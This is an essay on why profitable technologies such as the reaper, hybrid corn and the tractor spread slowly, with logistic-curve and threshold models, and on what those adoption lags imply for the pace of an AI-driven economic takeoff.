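# Why profitable automation spreads slowly, and what that means for AI takeoff

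## The adoption lag and the takeoff question

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new machine, product or method among the people and firms that could use it, and across the uses each has for it. Economists have measured it since the 1950s, at first mainly on farms and in factories, and it is usually slow. Machines that cut their owners' costs have often taken fifteen years or more to spread from a small minority of their eventual users to nearly all of them.

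The same evidence bears on how soon artificial intelligence could transform the economy. Highly capable AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work of a skilled professional at a computer, could raise the world's output enormously. How soon it does so depends on both how fast the systems improve and how fast firms put them to work. AI researchers call this transition "takeoff", and they disagree about whether it will last years or months.

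### Why slow adoption is a puzzle

In the simplest economic theory, a firm compares the available ways of producing its output and picks the cheapest. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, a study of the American farm tractor, Manuelli and Seshadri point out that firms should then adopt a profitable innovation at once, or after some delay due to adjustment costs. The measured delays run to decades. Economists have explained them with many "frictions", including slow learning, skills tied to the old equipment, poor information and resistance from groups that stand to lose. Manuelli and Seshadri think that improving machines and rising wages can explain the tractor's pace of adoption without any of these frictions.

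The length of the delay depends on which event it is measured from. Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in separating invention (the first demonstration that something can work), innovation (its first commercial use) and diffusion. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed in 1942 that controlled nuclear fission was possible. The Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began generating commercial power about fifteen years later, and more than thirty years after that, reactors supplied about a fifth of American electricity. On the evidence Grubler cites, major innovations typically take fifteen to forty years to get from invention to first commercial use, and slow adoption by buyers can't explain that gap because no commercial product exists yet.

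Measuring the lag only until a firm adopts a technology can also understate it, because a firm that has bought its first machine may go on doing most of its work the old way. In *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, Battisti and Stoneman studied computer-controlled machine tools in British metalworking and engineering. Many years after the tools came into use, most firms could have them while only a small share of the industry's output was made with them. Use within firms tended to lag behind the spread from firm to firm, so a count of firms with at least one machine overstates how far production has changed.

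### The logistic curve and the 10–90 lag

Plotted against time, the share of users who have adopted a technology usually traces an S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish. The standard description is the logistic curve. Let p be the share of eventual users who have adopted. Then

dp/dt = b · p(1 − p)

where b sets the speed. Growth is slow early on because few have adopted, and slow late because few remain. It peaks at p = ½, where it equals b/4 a year. Dividing both sides by p(1 − p) and integrating gives

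ln[p/(1 − p)] = b(t − t₀)

where t₀ is the date at which half have adopted. At 10 percent adoption the left-hand side equals ln(1/9), and at 90 percent it equals ln 9. The difference is 2 ln 9, or ln 81, so the time between the two points is

10–90 lag = ln(81)/b ≈ 4.39/b

With a 15-year lag, b is about 0.29, and adoption peaks at the midpoint, when about 7 percent of eventual users adopt each year. With a 5-year lag, b is about 0.88 and the peak is 22 percent a year. The tails are long, so going from 1 to 99 percent adoption takes slightly more than twice as long as going from 10 to 90 percent.

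An S-curve that fits adoption data well reveals little about the cause, because two different families of theory predict that shape. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, describes both. In one, firms learn from earlier adopters or compete with them, so each adoption changes the prospects of the next. In the other, firms differ in the price at which a machine becomes worth buying. As the machine grows steadily cheaper, a few firms adopt it first, then the many in the middle, and finally the stragglers.

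### How long the lags have been

*Long Waves, Technology Diffusion, and Substitution* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 1991) uses the 10–90 lag to compare canals, railways, roads and locomotives. The working-paper version of *Time for a Change* (Grubler, 1995) extends the comparison to 265 processes of change in the United States. *Diffusion Lags and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Jovanovic and Lach) finds that new products gain only 4.3 percent of their potential market a year. If that pace held constant, they would take nearly nineteen years to go from 10 to 90 percent. Manuelli and Seshadri report an average 10–90 lag of 15 years for the 21 innovations that Jovanovic and Lach examined, and they collect several more lags from older studies.

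| What spread | 10–90 lag (years) | Implied b | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid corn | 4–12 | 0.37–1.10 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
| Cars replacing horses, US | 12 | 0.37 | Grubler |
| 21 innovations, average | 15 | 0.29 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
| Diesel and electric locomotives replacing steam, several countries | about 15 | 0.29 | Grubler and Nakicenovic |
| 265 processes, US, commonest range | 15–30 | 0.15–0.29 | Grubler |
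| Basic oxygen steel furnaces | over 20 | under 0.22 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 | 0.18 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
| High-pressure coal-fired generating units | over 25 | under 0.18 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
| Canal network, US | 31 | 0.14 | Grubler |
| Steam locomotives | 54 | 0.08 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
| Railway network, US | 55 | 0.08 | Grubler |
| Surfaced roads, US | 64 | 0.07 | Grubler |

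Manuelli and Seshadri say the lag was 15 to 30 years for "most" of the 265 processes. Grubler makes the weaker claim that the largest number fall in that range, and puts the mean at 40 to 60 years, with a standard deviation about as large. The collection also includes changes such as the spread of literacy and the fall in infant mortality, so its mean is a poor guide to how long machines take to spread.

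Estimates for a single machine can differ too. One of the studies that Manuelli and Seshadri cite gives a lag of 25 years for diesel locomotives. Grubler and Nakicenovic get about 15 for diesel and electric locomotives together, and Grubler's working paper uses 12. The choice of countries and of what to count probably explains much of the spread. I would not trust any one row to be accurate to better than a factor of two.

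How fast a technology spreads seems to depend a good deal on what kind of thing it is. The American railway network took 55 years to grow from a tenth to nine-tenths of its full length, whereas new locomotives replaced old ones on existing track far faster. Cars displaced horses in 12 years, and catalytic converters later took the same time to spread through the American car fleet. Grubler attributes the match to horses and cars both having working lives of about ten to twelve years, which let owners switch as the old one wore out.

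All these figures describe technologies that succeeded. Nineteenth-century American inventors registered more than a thousand patents for devices to catch sparks from wood-burning locomotives, but the problem went away only when diesel and electric engines replaced steam. Such failures have no 10–90 lag, so they drop out of the averages.

### Whether the lags have shortened

The best-known evidence of acceleration concerns a different lag, the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated this lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The average was 45 years (their 2008 draft gave 47, with a median of 35). Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. For each decade later that a technology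 was invented, the lag was 4.3 years shorter on average. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology. Comin and Hobijn point out that it cannot continue forever.

Comin and Hobijn inferred most of these arrival dates from the shape of later data. In their model, the use of a technology rises steeply just after it reaches a country and then flattens, so a curve that is still bending sharply implies a recent arrival. The method gave plausible and precise dates for about two-thirds of the country-technology pairs. For nearly a third, it put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented, and they dropped those cases.

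Fink and colleagues applied a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average adoption lag of 41 years, falling from nearly 120 for steam and motor ships to 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. The 4G figure is based on the number of people within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Some recent technologies were still slow. Solar power took 56 years from the first silicon cell, and electric cars took 37 from a 1973 prototype. Because the lag is measured from invention, it includes all the years when solar panels were a bad purchase.

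A technology that arrives faster does not necessarily reach saturation faster. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared electricity with computing, both of which are used in most industries and prompt further invention in them. They date the electric era in the United States from 1894, when electricity supplied about 1 percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry, to 1929, when its spread levelled off. Computing reached its own 1 percent mark in 1971, and its share of the capital stock was still rising three decades later.

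Countries also differ in how heavily they use the technologies they have. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) treats a technology's arrival date and its intensity of use separately. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow a logistic path when the measure includes intensity of use. The 10–90 lag is therefore a good summary of who has a machine but a weaker one of how much work the machine does.

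### What "profitable" leaves open

A machine described as profitable may be profitable only on average. A harvester that saves money on a typical farm can lose money on a small one, and hybrid corn was worth more to farmers in some regions than in others. Even a farmer who will eventually profit from a machine may do better to wait, because wages are still low or because next year's model will be much better. A factory may profit only after complementary investment, the changes in buildings, skills and organisation that the machine needs. And a machine that is profitable for a new business may not be worth buying for the owner of a working water wheel, who cannot recover the money already spent on it.

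In all these cases, the delay is consistent with good business sense. Learning and financing explain a different kind of delay, in which the machine would already be profitable for the buyer, but the buyer either does not know it or cannot raise the money. The cause of a delay matters for prediction because a better machine shortens delays caused by the machine's own faults, but may do little for a firm that still has to rebuild its factory or find a lender.

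### Capability takeoff and economic takeoff

Capability takeoff is the rise in the best AI systems' abilities from roughly human level to far beyond it. Economic takeoff is the AI-driven acceleration of total economic output. Either can be slow, taking years and having large visible effects along the way, or fast, taking months or less with few such effects beforehand.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures takeoff by capability, as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100, the paper's author gave roughly even odds that this would take less than three years and about a 10 percent chance that it would take less than three months, but warned that the numbers were not robust. The measure is based on what AI *could* automate, so a system counts in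 full even if no firm has installed it.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would require growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas at 3 percent a year output takes about 23 years to double. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to have already transformed the world by the time very powerful ones arrived.

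Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, rejected that picture. He expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until a sudden end, with no explosive growth that anyone would live through. He was willing to argue on Christiano's terms if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days could count as the first one-year doubling.

Takeoff can also be slow in technology but abrupt in output. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but has no major economic effect until it is close to transforming the economy.

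The adoption lag affects how far firms' use of AI falls behind what AI can do. Suppose a capability takeoff lasts three years and starts when 10 percent of AI's eventual users have adopted it. If adoption follows a logistic curve and takes 15 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, 21 percent of those users will have adopted AI by the end of the takeoff. If it takes 5 years, 61 percent will have.

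## Farm size, fixed costs and differing returns

A mechanical reaper is a horse-drawn machine that cuts standing grain, a job farmhands used to do with scythes and cradles. Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, but American farmers bought few for the next twenty years. *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016) reports that the McCormicks sold two in 1840, seven in 1842 and 29 in 1843. In 1859 they sold more than 5,000.

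The traditional explanation for the surge was the Crimean War, which held back Russian grain exports and raised the price of wheat. In 1966 the economic historian Paul David proposed another explanation, that most farms had been too small for the machine to pay for itself.

### The threshold model

A reaper has a large fixed cost, meaning a cost that stays the same however little grain the machine cuts. Its owner gives up interest on the purchase price and loses part of the machine's value to wear each year. The benefit is mostly harvest wages saved, and it grows with the acreage. Let F be the yearly fixed cost, s the saving per acre and a the farm's acres of grain. Buying pays when

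a · s > F

so the threshold size, the smallest farm for which the savings cover the fixed cost, is

a* = F/s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reaper costs $30 a year and saves $0.75 an acre. The break-even threshold is 40 acres. A farmer with 80 acres gains $30 a year by buying, and one with 20 acres loses $15. If harvest wages rise by 25 percent, and the whole saving is wages, the saving rises to about $0.94 an acre and the threshold drops to 32 acres. A 20 percent cut in the reaper's yearly cost, to $24, would have the same effect on the threshold. In either case, farmers with between 32 and 40 acres would now gain by buying, although they have learned nothing new and the machine has not changed.

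David put the actual threshold at about 46 acres of grain at the start of the 1850s. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a secondary account of the debate, reports that the average midwestern farm was 21 acres below the threshold in 1849–53 and only 5 acres below it in the next four years. The average farm therefore had about 25 acres of grain in the first period. By the second, the threshold had fallen to about 35 acres and the average had risen to about 30. The fall in the threshold closed more of the gap than the rise in acreage did. The threshold fell because railway building had pushed up wages relative to the price of a reaper.

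*Paul Allen David* (Guinnane and Wright, 2023) describes average acreage as overtaking the threshold. On these figures it never quite did, but the model does not require this, because adoption depends on how many farms are above the threshold, and many can be above it while the average farm is still below.

### From a spread of farm sizes to an S-curve

As the threshold falls, the largest farms adopt first. If most farms are mid-sized, adoption follows an S-curve. The table below continues the invented example. Half the farms have more than 32 acres of grain, a tenth have more than about 67, and wages rise by 25 percent from each row to the next.

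| Saving per acre | Threshold (acres) | Share of farms above the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.38 | 78 | 6% |
| $0.48 | 63 | 12% |
| $0.60 | 50 | 21% |
| $0.75 | 40 | 34% |
| $0.94 | 32 | 50% |
| $1.17 | 26 | 66% |
| $1.46 | 20 | 79% |
| $1.83 | 16 | 88% |
| $2.29 | 13 | 94% |

The wage rise that lowers the threshold from 40 acres to 32 puts another 16 percent of all farms above it, while an equal rise that lowers the threshold from 63 acres to 50 adds only 9 percent.

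David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, gives conditions under which the result is exactly the logistic curve. Let the share of farms with more than z acres be 1/[1 + (z/m)^γ], where m is the median size and a higher γ means that farms are closer to one another in size. Let the threshold start at a₀ and fall at a constant proportional rate λ. The share D of farms that have adopted by time t then satisfies

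ln[D/(1 − D)] = γ ln(m/a₀) + γλt

which is a logistic curve with speed b = γλ. The table uses γ = 3. If wages rise by 3 percent a year and nothing else changes, b is about 0.09 and the 10–90 lag is about 50 years. If the machine's yearly cost also falls by 3 percent a year, the lag is about 25 years. With γ = 6, so that farms differ less in size, it would be about 12.

Every farmer in this model knows the facts and buys the machine once it is profitable. The lag comes entirely from differences in farm size and from how quickly wages and prices change. David points out that, if his model is right, we can't infer anything about a machine's profitability from the adoption speed estimated by fitting a logistic curve.

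Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, tested the model on Ontario, where reapers spread rapidly in the 1860s. Pomfret compared the threshold with the whole distribution of farm sizes, whereas David had compared it with the average farm. This made it possible to predict the number of reapers at each date, and the predictions followed the actual path of adoption.

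Pomfret then asked how many reapers Ontario would have had without certain changes. Improvements to the machine mattered most, followed by growth in the scale of grain farming, then wages and prices. David had ranked wages and prices above farm size, and Pomfret attributed the disagreement to David's reliance on averages. The effect of each change also depended on the others. A small rise in wages added few reapers while the threshold was above the size of nearly all farms, but far more once it had fallen to around the size of most farms.

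### Sharing and hiring

In the model, each reaper works on a single farm. But two neighbours with 20 acres each could reach a 40-acre threshold by buying one together, and Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, showed that many farmers bought reapers jointly. In a random sample from the McCormick company's sales ledgers, joint buyers bought 24 percent of the reapers sold in 1854 and 23 percent of those sold in 1859. Olmstead did not count a sale as joint if the second person had only guaranteed the first one's debt.

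Other owners cut their neighbours' grain for a fee. Pomfret estimated that a reaper could cut about 110 acres a season, several times what the average midwestern farm grew, so most owners had capacity to spare. In the invented example, a farmer with 20 acres comes out $3 ahead by hiring a reaper at $0.60 an acre, but would lose $15 by owning one.

Olmstead also pointed out that a farmer who owned a reaper could safely sow more wheat, so some farmers may have had large acreages because they had bought the machine. Olmstead's *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* reports that farm size and tractor adoption also influenced each other. He objected, too, that David had treated the reaper as a finished product from the start, when the machines of the 1830s were heavy and unreliable. David's 2003 account does mention one significant improvement, which McCormick patented in 1845.

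The threshold depends heavily on how long the machine is assumed to last. At 6 percent interest, a $126 reaper costs its owner about $30 a year if it lasts five years and about $17 if it lasts ten. With a saving of $0.75 an acre, the longer life would lower the threshold from 40 acres to 23. Olmstead cites an Illinois agricultural committee of the 1850s that assumed five years. An error in the assumed lifetime could therefore shift the threshold by as much as the entire fall David used to explain the boom.

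Twenty years later, *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode, 1995) found surprisingly many small farmers among the early buyers. Olmstead and Rhode argued that local markets for reaper services had helped the reaper spread faster, and that historians should stop treating each northern farm as a self-contained unit. Pomfret had found no evidence of sharing in Ontario, but admitted that the case against it was "far from proven". Economists nonetheless went on calculating thresholds for the tractor (Gross, 2017, *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*).

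Harvesting machines are hard to share because ripe grain has to be brought in within a few weeks and neighbours' fields ripen at about the same time. Threshing, which separates the grain from the straw, can wait, so one machine can serve many farms. A thresher in the 1860s cost $500 to $1,000 and needed nine men to run it, far too much for most farms, so travelling crews took the machines from farm to farm and charged about five cents a bushel.

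Farm size still mattered. Guinnane and Wright report that, in the 1860 census, farms with more land made heavier use of implements. David's model is still right that a machine must do enough work to cover its fixed cost, but that work includes all the land the machine will cut, whoever owns it. Where farmers can hire machines easily, a small farm may use one long before it could justify buying one.

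### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn is a useful comparison with the reaper because seed has almost no fixed cost. A farmer with a small field can buy a small bag. Breeders produce hybrid seed by crossing inbred lines, and farmers have to buy it every year because grain saved from the crop yields less when replanted.

Zvi Griliches studied its spread across the United States in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the paper that established diffusion as a subject for economists. He took the share P of each state's corn acreage that farmers planted with hybrid seed, and fitted the curve

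P(t) = K/[1 + e^−(c + bt)]

Griliches then summarized each state's history by its starting date, its speed b and its ceiling K, the share at which adoption would level off. He dated the start to when hybrids reached 10 percent. He estimated a separate ceiling for each state, and it was lower where corn was a marginal crop, although David remembers the ceiling as fixed at 100 percent.

The starting dates depended largely on the seed companies. A hybrid bred for Iowa would not suit Alabama's soil, climate and pests, so companies had to develop varieties for each area. They went first to areas where sales would repay the work, those with a lot of corn and farms large enough to be worth a salesman's visit. A southern farmer who grew no hybrid corn in the early years may have had no suitable seed to buy.

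Griliches attributed the speed of adoption to profitability. Hybrids raised yields by about 15 to 20 percent everywhere, so they added more grain on better land. Land that had yielded 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10, and land that had yielded 20 gained 3 to 4. Hybrids spread faster in states where the gain per acre was larger and where the typical farm grew more corn. This is why the 10–90 lag for hybrid corn ranges from 4 to 12 years.

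Rural sociologists objected that farmers also cared whether a new crop fitted their existing practices and beliefs. Griliches replied that a poor fit would lower profits as well, so the two explanations did not compete. David thinks this reply raised a problem for Griliches. To get the most from hybrid corn, a farmer might need fertiliser tanks, a new well, better weed control and enough cash to buy seed again after a failed harvest. Neighbouring farms differed in all these ways, so a state's average profit cannot explain why one farmer adopted and the next did not. Some holdouts would have been what David calls "rational non-adopters".

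David also noticed that the estimated speed of adoption depends on the area each curve covers. A single curve for the whole country would be much flatter than the curves for most states, because the South started late. In Griliches's interpretation, the flatter curve would mean that hybrid corn was less profitable nationally, even though much of the delay came from farmers waiting for local varieties.

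Within a state, hybrid corn still spread faster than most machines do. A farmer could try it on one field and plant more the next spring if it did well, with only a season's seed and land at risk. A farmer who wanted a reaper had to buy a whole machine, paying in advance for several years of harvesting. Switching to hybrids also did not make old equipment worthless. The comparison somewhat overstates how fast hybrid corn spread, because the state curves leave out the years before a suitable variety went on sale.

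### Hybrid maize in Kenya

Half a century after Griliches's study, many Kenyan farmers were still not planting hybrid maize, although it raised yields substantially on average. Others switched back and forth between hybrid and traditional seed from year to year. Tavneet Suri studied why in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (2011), using repeated surveys of about 1,200 farming households between 1997 and 2004.

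Comparing the yields of hybrid and traditional fields would not settle the matter, because more skilled farmers might be more likely to choose hybrids. Following the same households over time can remove the effect of lasting differences in skill. But the standard version of that method assumes that hybrid seed gives every household the same boost, and Suri wanted to test exactly that assumption. In simplified form, she let household i's gain in yield be

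gainᵢ = β + φθᵢ

where β is the average gain, θᵢ is a lasting characteristic of the household that affects its yields, and φ is how strongly the gain depends on that characteristic. No survey records θᵢ directly. Suri inferred it from each household's history of seed use. If farmers take their own likely gains into account, those who always plant hybrids, those who never do and those who switch should differ in θᵢ, and their yields should reveal how.

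Returns to hybrid seed differed a great deal between households. Households that planted hybrids in every survey year had moderate gains. Those that switched in and out had gains close to zero, so they lost little by going back to traditional seed. Surprisingly, a small group that never planted hybrids would have had the largest gains in yield. These households tended to be far from the dealers who sold seed and fertiliser, and Suri concluded that the cost of obtaining supplies kept them from planting hybrids. Gross lists the study among those that explain slow diffusion by differences in costs and benefits.

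The evidence about that last group is partly indirect. Suri measured yields and inferred much of the cost from the fact that these farmers did not adopt hybrid maize. Their distance from dealers supports the inference. But the method assumes that farmers have a fair idea of what they would gain, and a farmer who did not adopt because he underestimated hybrid maize could look much the same in the data.

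The Kenyan results do show why a high average return is weak evidence that the holdouts are making a mistake. To see this with the simpler numbers of the reaper example, suppose three farms have 100 acres of grain each and seven have 20. If all ten bought a reaper that costs $30 a year and saves $0.75 an acre, they would gain $3 a year on average, but the three large farms would gain $45 each and the seven small ones would lose $15 each. Someone who knew only the average would think the seven small farms were missing out on a profit, and someone who looked only at the farms that had bought reapers would be even more sure of it.

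Judging whether holdouts are mistaken therefore requires evidence about their own gains and costs, and the answer affects what would help them. Advice about hybrid seed would do little for the Kenyan farmers who gain almost nothing from it. If Suri is right about the farmers with the most to gain, they need a closer seed dealer.

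## Better tractors and rising wages

American farmers began buying tractors in the 1910s to do the pulling that horses and mules had done. The 10–90 lag, measured by the share of farms with a tractor, was at least 35 years. Farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960.

Manuelli and Seshadri conclude that farmers adopted tractors about as fast as it became profitable to do so. Tractor prices alone don't explain the delay, because after inflation a mid-size tractor cost about as much in the 1940s and 1950s as it had in the 1920s. The price had fallen sharply between 1910 and 1920 and risen somewhat in the 1930s. Manuelli and Seshadri argue that a farmer in 1925 would have got a worse tractor for the money than a farmer in 1950, and could hire labour more cheaply.

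### A farmer who rents everything

In their model, a farmer rents tractors, horses and land by the year and hires labour at the going wage. These rental markets work perfectly, so a small farm can rent a tenth of a tractor. This removes the fixed cost that gives large farms their advantage in David's threshold model.

Each year the farmer chooses the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land. Tractors and their drivers produce one kind of pulling power, and horses and their drivers produce another. The farmer combines the two, then adds land and other labour to grow crops. Manuelli and Seshadri took wages, interest rates and the prices of tractors, horses and crops from the historical record. They let the price of land adjust until farmers wanted to use exactly the amount of land available.

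The farmer in the model cares about the services a tractor provides, so one tractor of twice the quality counts the same as two ordinary ones. To measure quality, Manuelli and Seshadri combined price and sales data collected by William White with technical details from published tractor tests. From 1,345 observations of tractor models between 1920 and 1955, they estimated how much each feature added to the price. Other things equal, a tractor with 10 percent more horsepower cost about 6 percent more, and one with rubber tyres cost about 18 percent more. On this measure, the quality of the average tractor more than doubled over the period, while its price rose only modestly.

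Farm wages changed little between 1910 and 1930, fell by half between 1930 and 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Farming with horses takes a lot of labour, so low wages made horses more competitive with tractors. The size of this effect depends on how readily farmers replace one input with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1 percent.

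| Pair of inputs | Elasticity of substitution | Effect of a 10 percent change in relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tractor services and horse services | 5.46 | Ratio of tractor to horse services changes by about 68 percent |
| Tractors and labour | 1.7 | Tractor services per driver change by about 18 percent |
| Horses and labour | 1.1 | Horses per driver change by about 11 percent |

When wages rise, a farmer can save more labour by using more or better tractors than by using more horses, so the cost of horse work rises more than the cost of tractor work. The two kinds of work are such close substitutes that a small difference in cost leads farmers to shift a great deal of work to tractors.

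### Wages or quality?

Manuelli and Seshadri reran the model, removing one cause at a time. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few in every decade, especially after 1940.

In their abstract, Manuelli and Seshadri call rising wages the more important cause, but these results suggest that better tractors had a larger effect. Wages may matter more for the timing, since they doubled in the decade when adoption sped up. The result for quality also depends on some guesswork, because the detailed data begin in 1920 and Manuelli and Seshadri estimated how good a tractor was in 1910 by extending the trend of the 1920s and early 1930s backwards.

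They suggest that diesel locomotives had a similar history, though they did not test this with a separate model. The first American one dates from 1924, but railways adopted them widely only in the 1940s and 1950s, when the engines were better and labour cost more.

### How demanding the test was

The close match between the model and the actual number of tractors is less impressive than it looks. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the actual ratio of tractors to farm output in 1910 and 1960. They also set the model's farm productivity in each year so that its output equalled actual output. The model therefore had to give about the right number of tractors in 1910 and 1960, and could be far off only in the years between.

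An earlier version from 2003, which by its own account fitted the parameters to 1910 alone, still had a correlation of 0.99 between predicted and actual tractor numbers. This partly answers the objection, but any two series that climb steeply for fifty years will be highly correlated. The 2003 model also differed in other ways, such as letting less skilled farmers leave for the city.

The treatment of time is a more serious weakness. A farmer who rents by the year would respond at once to each year's wages and prices, and real farmers don't. Manuelli and Seshadri fed the model five-year averages. As they acknowledge in a footnote, this in a sense takes the place of adjustment costs, so the model is not quite as frictionless as the title suggests.

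The model does better on farm employment and land prices, which it was not built to match. Its predictions have a correlation with the data of 0.73 for farm employment and 0.67 for land prices. It does worse on horses, which disappear much faster in the model after 1940 than they did on real farms.

The model's assumption of perfect rental markets is an exaggeration, but many farmers did hire out their tractors. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001) reports that in surveys from 1915 to 1922, at least 40 percent of tractors did some work for hire on other farms. Owners with small farms were especially likely to hire theirs out. Still, the model can predict only the total number of tractors. It can't explain why some farmers had one and others did not.

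I think better tractors and rising wages are enough to produce a delay of roughly the right length, but this doesn't show that frictions played no part. Other economists give the tractor-and-wage explanation more credit. In a set of lecture slides titled *Technology Diffusion*, Stokey (2018) describes the slow spread of the tractor as a long-standing puzzle that cost and profitability explain well.

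### The case that farmers were too slow

Studies using the threshold model had mostly concluded that farmers were slow to buy tractors. Sally Clarke estimated that a Corn Belt farm needed 100 acres to justify a tractor in 1929, but found that only about half the farms above that size had one, which she blamed largely on a shortage of credit. Byron Lew, who studied the Canadian prairies, allowed for farmers' uncertainty about the value of their crops. According to Manuelli and Seshadri, such refinements improve the threshold model's fit, but adoption still looks too slow.

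Olmstead and Rhode give several reasons to distrust such thresholds. Historians disagree about whether tractors or horses had the higher fixed cost, since a tractor costs more to buy but horses eat whether or not they work. If horses had the higher fixed cost, small farms should have bought tractors and large farms should have kept their horses, which is the opposite of what happened. Most studies also found a small difference in cost between the two, so a modest error in any price could move the threshold a long way.

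Cost per acre also doesn't include the value of speed. A two-horse team might plough an acre more cheaply than a small tractor but fail to plough enough acres before the season ended. Many farmers also took on more land once they had a tractor. Among Illinois owners in 1916 who called their tractors profitable, about a third had expanded, by an average of 120 acres. In the Dakotas, 44 percent of adopters had expanded, by an average of 139 acres. A farm that was too small to justify a tractor when its owner bought one might therefore be large enough a year later.

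These objections weaken the evidence that adoption was too slow, but they don't show that it was fast enough. Martini and Silberberg addressed that question in *The Diffusion of Tractor Technology* (2006), using a model of Iowa farms between the wars. They put a value on the farmer's own time and on the hours a tractor saved in each task. They estimated that the seemingly slow pace maximised farmers' wealth, and that tractors spread widely only after the implements they pulled had improved.

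Olmstead and Rhode also estimated what drove tractor adoption across the states between 1920 and 1960. Growth in cropland per farm explained about 8 percent of the rise in the logarithm of the odds that a farm had a tractor. Falling tractor and fuel costs relative to wages explained another 22 percent, although neither cost had a statistically significant effect by itself. Most of the rise showed up only as differences between years, which the measured variables didn't explain. Olmstead and Rhode stress better tractors, which would produce this pattern, but the estimates can't rule out slow learning, because the spread of information among farmers would produce it too.

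### How fast farmers stopped investing in horses

Part of the disagreement comes from different ways of measuring adoption. Olmstead and Rhode estimated both how many American farms had a tractor and what share of total farm horsepower came from tractors.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1920 | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 65% |
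| 1950 | 47% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 97% |

Investment changed even faster. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new pulling power farmers added each year, except in the worst years of the Depression. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were raising only half the colts needed to maintain the number of working animals. The average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. Most of the money was already going into tractors, but animals born before the change kept working for years.

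Horses also became cheaper as tractors spread. By 1925 the real price of a horse was less than half its 1915 level, and feed prices had fallen too. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this kept horses competitive and delayed the tractor, especially in the South. Manuelli and Seshadri found that holding horse prices at their 1910 level made hardly any difference in their model, because the horse was a minor part of the cost of horse work. Feed was the major part, but the test they describe covers only horse prices, so it does not settle whether cheap feed delayed tractors.

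### What early tractors could not do

In 1940, about four-fifths of the farms with tractors still had horses or mules. The main reason seems to have been that tractors could not yet do many farm jobs, or had only recently become able to do them.

The first tractor to sell in large numbers was the Ford company's Fordson, launched in 1917. It could plough, and it could pull machines that harvested grain. But it sat low and its wheels were a fixed distance apart, so it would have crushed growing corn or cotton, which farmers plant in rows and weed during the season. Gross cites a 1922 study that found such tractors could do 77 percent of the field operations for common grains but only 38 percent of those for row crops.

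A tractor that did 38 percent of the operations replaced a smaller share of the horses. According to estimates in the 1922 study, a corn farm needed four to six horses for jobs the tractor could not do, and five or six could work the entire farm without a tractor. A farmer who bought a tractor would have paid for it and still fed almost as many horses as before.

International Harvester solved the problem with the Farmall, which went on general sale in 1925. It had high clearance, adjustable wheels, and a powered shaft that could drive the implements behind it. Other manufacturers copied the design. Fixed-width models made up 96 percent of the tractors that four leading manufacturers produced between 1917 and 1928, but general-purpose models made up more than 85 percent between 1933 and 1940.

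Gross used records from about a thousand midwestern counties to test whether this change in design affected where tractors spread. Between 1925 and 1930, each additional percentage point of a county's farmland planted with wheat was associated with an increase about 0.4 percentage points larger in the share of farms with tractors. Corn acreage made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed, and the corn counties caught up. Differences in farm size, local finance, rainfall and distance from dealers did not explain this pattern. In 1940, farmers in wheat counties were more likely to have a tractor made before 1930, and those in corn counties were more likely to have one made after 1935.

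Gross uses "scale" for the number of people who use a technology and "scope" for the range of jobs it can do. Early tractors spread quickly within the jobs they suited. If they had spread through the corn counties as quickly as through the wheat counties, about 25 percent more midwestern farms would have had one in 1930, but there would have been little difference by 1940. So the fixed-width design explains a delay of roughly a decade in the corn counties, but it cannot explain the whole fifty-year history.

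In the South, picking cotton still took many workers, and landlords on most plantations secured them through yearly contracts with tenants and sharecroppers. A tractor for ploughing saved little if the landlord had to keep the same families until the harvest. Tractors spread much sooner in Texas and Oklahoma, where growers could hire migrant pickers.

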